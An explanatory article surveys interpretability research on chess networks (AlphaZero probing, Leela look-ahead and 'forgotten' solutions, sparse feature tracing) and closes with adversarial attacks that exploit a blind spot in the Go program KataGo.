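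$$r^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_n (c_n - \hat{c}_n)^2}{\sum_n (c_n - \bar{c})^2},$$

where *ĉ* is the prediction and *c̄* the average value. Suppose three positions have mobility scores of 1, 2 and 6, and the probe predicts 2, 2 and 5. The squared errors add up to 2 and the squared distances from the average add up to 14, so *r*² is 0.86. Always predicting the average would score zero.

### Which concepts appear, and when

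AlphaZero's training lasted a million steps, but most of the change came early. During the first 16,000 steps, probes could barely predict Stockfish's total score from the network's activations. By 64,000 steps, *r*² at the tenth layer was above 0.75, and it levelled off after around 128,000 steps. Many other concepts became easier to predict starting at about 32,000 steps, when the network's choice of opening moves was also changing quickly.

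How easily a concept can be read from the network also depends on the layer. Over the first few layers, it becomes easier to read whether a player can capture the enemy queen, as the small filters gradually pass on information about distant pieces. Checkmate threats by the opponent keep getting easier to read through all the layers, which suggests that the network computes some of the opponent's possible moves.

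Probes predicted Stockfish's overall score for threats best from an early layer and much less accurately from later ones. The network may use this information and then discard it, or store it in a form that a weighted sum can't recover. Probes also did badly on several pawn concepts, perhaps because there are many pawns on the board and the penalty limits a probe to a few activations.

A second training run produced a similar pattern of concepts, but move probabilities in the opening varied between runs. At one well-known point in the Ruy Lopez opening, two of four runs assigned about 90% probability to one reply, and the other two assigned nearly as much to a different one. Human theorists consider both replies sound.

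McGrath and colleagues also tried to predict AlphaZero's estimate of the game's result from piece counts alone:

$$\hat{v} = \tanh\left(w_P d_P + w_N d_N + w_B d_B + w_R d_R + w_Q d_Q + b\right),$$

where each *d* is the difference between the players' numbers of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks or queens, and tanh keeps the result between −1 and 1. By about 128,000 steps, the weights had settled close to the conventional piece values, which nobody had given to AlphaZero. When the researchers used Stockfish's broader concepts instead, material became important first, followed by king safety, threats and mobility.

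Before seeing these results, the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, a co-author, studied games between successive versions and gave a similar account. He thought the version from 16,000 steps misjudged material, while later versions differed mainly in how well they handled king safety.

### When the queen can be captured

The researchers examined the probe's most extreme errors in predicting Stockfish's total score from the tenth layer. In all 12 of those where the probe favoured White more than Stockfish's formula did, White could capture Black's queen.

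The disagreement was greatest halfway through an exchange of queens. If Black has just taken White's queen and White is about to recapture, the formula scores White as a queen down. This doesn't hurt Stockfish, because its search plays out pending captures before applying the formula. AlphaZero's search may stop mid-exchange, so its network's evaluation has to account for the recapture.

AlphaZero's evaluation agrees with Stockfish's in most positions but differs where the two programs' search methods place different requirements on an evaluation. AlphaZero had therefore not simply rediscovered Stockfish's formula.

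### Does the network use what a probe can read?

A concept that a probe can detect in the network may have no effect on its moves. The probe may also be detecting something that merely accompanies the concept. If players with an exposed king often have a queen in danger too, a probe for the exposed king could partly be detecting the threat to the queen.

McGrath and colleagues included several controls:

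- **Probes on the raw input.** A probe can count a player's pieces directly from the input planes, so finding that count in a later layer means little. Many other concepts were easier to read from the inner layers than from the input.
- **Random targets.** They trained probes to predict random numbers, to check that a probe couldn't fit just anything.
- **Earlier versions of the network.** The positions and the probing method stayed the same throughout training, so any improvement had to come from changes in the network.

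These controls are good evidence that training made the concepts easier to read. To show that the network uses a concept, researchers have to change the activations and see whether its moves change.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) did this in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*. They used puzzles grouped by strategic theme and found a pattern of activations *v* for each theme. They then pushed a layer's activations towards that pattern:

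$$\tilde{z} = (1-\alpha)\,z + \alpha\beta\,\frac{\lVert z\rVert}{\lVert v\rVert}\,v,$$

where α and β set the size of the push. AlphaZero then solved more puzzles on the theme, and the gain was largest for the patterns that had best identified their theme in a separate test. At least some human concepts therefore correspond to activations that affect AlphaZero's choice of move.

### Searching for ideas missing from human games

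Probing can find only concepts that someone has already defined. Schut and colleagues wanted to find new ones, so they started from AlphaZero's choices. They picked positions where two late versions of the program, 75 Elo apart, preferred different moves. For each position, they compared the line of play AlphaZero's search preferred with lines it rejected. They looked for a pattern *v* that satisfied

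$$v \cdot z_t^{+} \ge v \cdot z_t^{-}$$

at every step *t*, where *z*<sup>+</sup> and *z*<sup>−</sup> are the activations along the preferred and rejected lines. They reversed the inequality for plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece. Among the possible patterns, they favoured those involving few activations.

Most candidates were too specific to be useful, so the team applied two filters. The first, teachability, tested whether an earlier version of AlphaZero could learn a concept. The team picked a version that chose the final version's move in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept, trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. For comparison, they also trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.

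The second filter tested each concept for novelty. The team recorded the network's activations on 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games. They kept a concept only if patterns from AlphaZero's games could reconstruct it more accurately than patterns from human games. This filter removed another 27.1%, leaving fewer than 2% of the original candidates.

This is only an indirect measure of what people know. Grandmasters may understand an idea but avoid it because it is hard to play accurately, so an idea that is rare in human games may not be new.

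### Teaching four grandmasters

Four players took part: Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each solved four puzzles on each of three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's analysis of those puzzles, and then solved new ones on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The paper gives percentages without naming the players, and the counts here follow from the number of puzzles:

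| Player | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |

All four players improved, but the fourth solved only one more puzzle than before. Together they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. If the answers were independent, a gap that large would occur by chance only a few times in a hundred. But each player solved several puzzles on the same concept, so the answers aren't independent and the evidence is weaker than that figure suggests.

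The cause of the improvement is also unclear. The paper describes no comparison group that solved both sets of puzzles without seeing AlphaZero's analysis, although the team did train the student network on random positions as a comparison. The second set may have been easier, or the players may have learned from the first that the natural move was usually wrong. Kramnik had also already studied AlphaZero closely. However, players sometimes considered AlphaZero's move in the final stage and then rejected it, so the scores may understate what they learned.

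In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to e3. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, inviting Black to attack it with a pawn, and then retreated to e3. The detour leaves Black's pawn on h6, where it weakens the king's position. In one line, White can then give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and still stand better, but the same sacrifice would lose if the pawn had not moved.

Strong players already use bishop moves to provoke weaknesses. Schut and colleagues think the new element is combining this with a slow, strategic queen sacrifice. They suggest that AlphaZero differs from people mainly in how it ranks familiar considerations, putting less emphasis on material and more on space and active pieces. This fits the second sense of "unintuitive", an idea that people can follow once they see it but would rarely propose.

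### Looking ahead without a search

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues studied a Leela network that chooses moves without a search. It is a transformer with 109 million weights and a separate list of activations for each square. The researchers count each player's turn as one move.

In one of their puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn captures it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. If the network considers this line when choosing the knight move, its activations for h4 should matter. The team tested this on about 22,500 puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker network didn't, using a method called activation patching:

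1. They ran the network on the puzzle and recorded the probability of the correct move.
2. They made a small change to the board, such as removing a piece, that greatly affected Leela's choice but hardly affected the weaker network's.
3. They ran the network on the changed board and saved the activations.
4. They ran it on the original puzzle again, but replaced one square's activations in one layer with the saved ones.

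If replacing activations makes the probability *p* of the correct move fall sharply, those activations held information the network needed. The researchers measured the fall in log odds, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)). In the tenth layer, replacing the activations for the square where the third move lands lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to take a probability from 50% to 13%. The largest effect among the 61 squares not directly involved averaged 0.55, enough to take it from 50% to 37%.

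One attention head in the twelfth layer often passes information from the third move's square to the first move's square. Zeroing this connection, one of about 1.5 million attention values, lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. A probe identified the third move's square 92% of the time, compared with 15% in an untrained network.

The patching results are stronger evidence than probing alone, because they show that changing the information changes the move. But the team chose difficult puzzles, and in 83% of them the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in the other puzzles.

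In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) found traces of look-ahead as far as the seventh move, although probes read that move with low accuracy. The mechanisms varied a lot between types of position. Disrupting the squares used in one line often made the network switch to another, which suggests that it evaluates more than one line.

These experiments don't show whether the network has a general procedure for looking ahead or a large collection of patterns that each span several moves. A network that had learned "a knight sacrifice works here if a rook can reach the edge" would also need information about the rook's destination. Telling the two apart would require testing the network on positions unlike those it was trained on, where stored patterns should fail before a general procedure does.

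### Correct moves that later layers reject

A network can look ahead correctly and still play the wrong move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) passed the activations from each layer of the same Leela network through the network's final step, which turns them into a choice of move. In some puzzles, a middle layer's activations produced the correct move, but the complete network played a different one.

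The researchers collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles. The network still showed signs of look-ahead on them, and a probe could read the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. Nearly half of the correct lines ended in checkmate. The network usually chose a quiet move over a sacrifice or another forcing move.

To see what changed between layers, they used Stockfish 8's hand-written concepts as measuring tools. For each concept *c*, they calculated how much a layer's preferred moves would change it on average:

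$$\Delta c = \sum_m p(m)\left[c(s_m) - c(s)\right],$$

where *s* is the current position, *s<sub>m</sub>* is the position after move *m*, and *p*(*m*) is the probability the layer gives that move. Suppose one move improves king safety by 0.4 pawns and another lowers it by 0.8. If the layer gives them probabilities of 75% and 25%, the average change is +0.1. The later layers increasingly favoured moves that protected the player's own king and reduced the opponent's threats.

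The team then shifted the activations near the end of the network to weaken its tendency to reduce threats. This recovered 71.7% of the forgotten solutions. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the altered network gained 519 correct solutions and lost 129. Shifts in random directions had much less effect.

This supports the idea that learned caution overrides correct solutions. But the shift also let the network solve about a third of the puzzles that no layer had solved before, so it did more than restore rejected moves. Puzzles often reward sacrifices, so any change that makes the network more aggressive may help it solve them. The same change could hurt in ordinary games, where caution is more often right.

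The training objective doesn't seem to be the cause. When Sandmann and colleagues ran the search that supplies Leela's training targets, it gave the correct move 93% of its visits on average. Such positions are probably so rare in training that the network never learned to make an exception for them.

### Tracing one decision

In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) tried to follow a newer Leela network's calculations from the board to the move. They trained sparse models to imitate each of its layers, including the attention steps. Like a sparse autoencoder, each model describes the activations with a few features at a time. They could then switch features on or off and measure the effect on later features and the move.

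In their main example, White's queen can give checkmate by capturing a pawn on h7. The network gives this move a probability of 28.8%, less than the 35.8% it gives another move, a pawn capture. One feature marks squares that an enemy rook defends along its row, and it is inactive on h7. When the researchers activated it there, the probability of the checkmating move fell to 9.3%, as one would expect if the network were checking whether Black could recapture.

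Removing White's g2 pawn, which has no bearing on the checkmate, raised the probability to 91.7%. Leaving the pawn on the board but switching off the feature that detected it had almost the same effect. Lin and colleagues conclude that the network gave too much weight to defence, much as in the forgotten puzzles. However, this is a single position chosen as an illustration.

They also checked descriptions of features against rules written by hand. Here precision is the share of activations that fit the description, and recall the share of fitting cases that the feature detects:

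| Description | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| An enemy knight | 100% | 100% |
| Squares the player's bishop can reach | 98.7% | 85.8% |
| A possible exchange of queens | 74.6% | 49.5% |
| A square where the enemy queen threatens checkmate in one | 67.0% | 10.0% |

The simple descriptions fit almost perfectly. The low recall for the last one may mean that several narrower features each cover some of the cases, and that people have not yet found the right description for each feature.

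A calculation can also move to different layers without any change to the network's weights. Maia-3 is an eight-layer network that imitates human players at a chosen rating. In *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, Litman (2026) raised that rating from 700 to 2500. For knight forks that attack the king and queen at once, the attention heads that mattered were on average 0.88 layers deeper at the higher rating.

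### A basic mistake by strong Go programs

Go provides a clearer example of a strong network that has not fully learned a basic concept. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to exploit weaknesses in the Go program KataGo. It got KataGo to form a large group of stones in a closed loop, then slowly surrounded the group and captured it. KataGo usually treated the group as safe until it was too late to save it.

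The attacking program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, without playing Go well in general. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, used the same method to beat KataGo in 14 of 15 games. Beginners learn to judge whether a group is in danger as one of their first skills, and KataGo even has designed inputs that mark groups with three or fewer liberties. Its learned judgement worked on the groups that normally arise in self-play but failed on an unusual shape. Researchers later tried two defences, further training against such attacks and a transformer in place of the convolutional network, but new attacks beat both.

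### How much is familiar, new or unread?

The evidence that chess networks represent familiar ideas is strongest for pieces, legal moves, material and immediate threats. Probes of AlphaZero also predicted about three-quarters of the variation in Stockfish's total score. Some of the remaining quarter comes from the limits of the probes and some from the two systems' different treatment of captures, so it doesn't measure how much of AlphaZero's knowledge is new.

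The evidence for new ideas is more modest. In one late layer, the activations from AlphaZero's games varied in 8,269 independent directions, compared with 7,857 for human games, a difference of about 5%. The raw positions showed no such difference. Schut and colleagues treat this as a rough sign of additional concepts, but a direction isn't necessarily an idea that a player would recognise. The researchers' examples mostly combine known ideas in unusual ways.

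Nobody yet knows what share of a chess network's features remains uninterpreted, because the methods most easily find features that already have names. Lin and colleagues extracted two kinds of sparse feature, and three chess players rated how consistently each feature responded to one kind of thing, on a scale from 1 to 5. The two kinds averaged 4.15 and 3.73, while ordinary units averaged 2.05, so many sparse features are at least partly understandable. But the paper lists only 21 features checked against rules, while the features in a single layer are numbered past 16,000.
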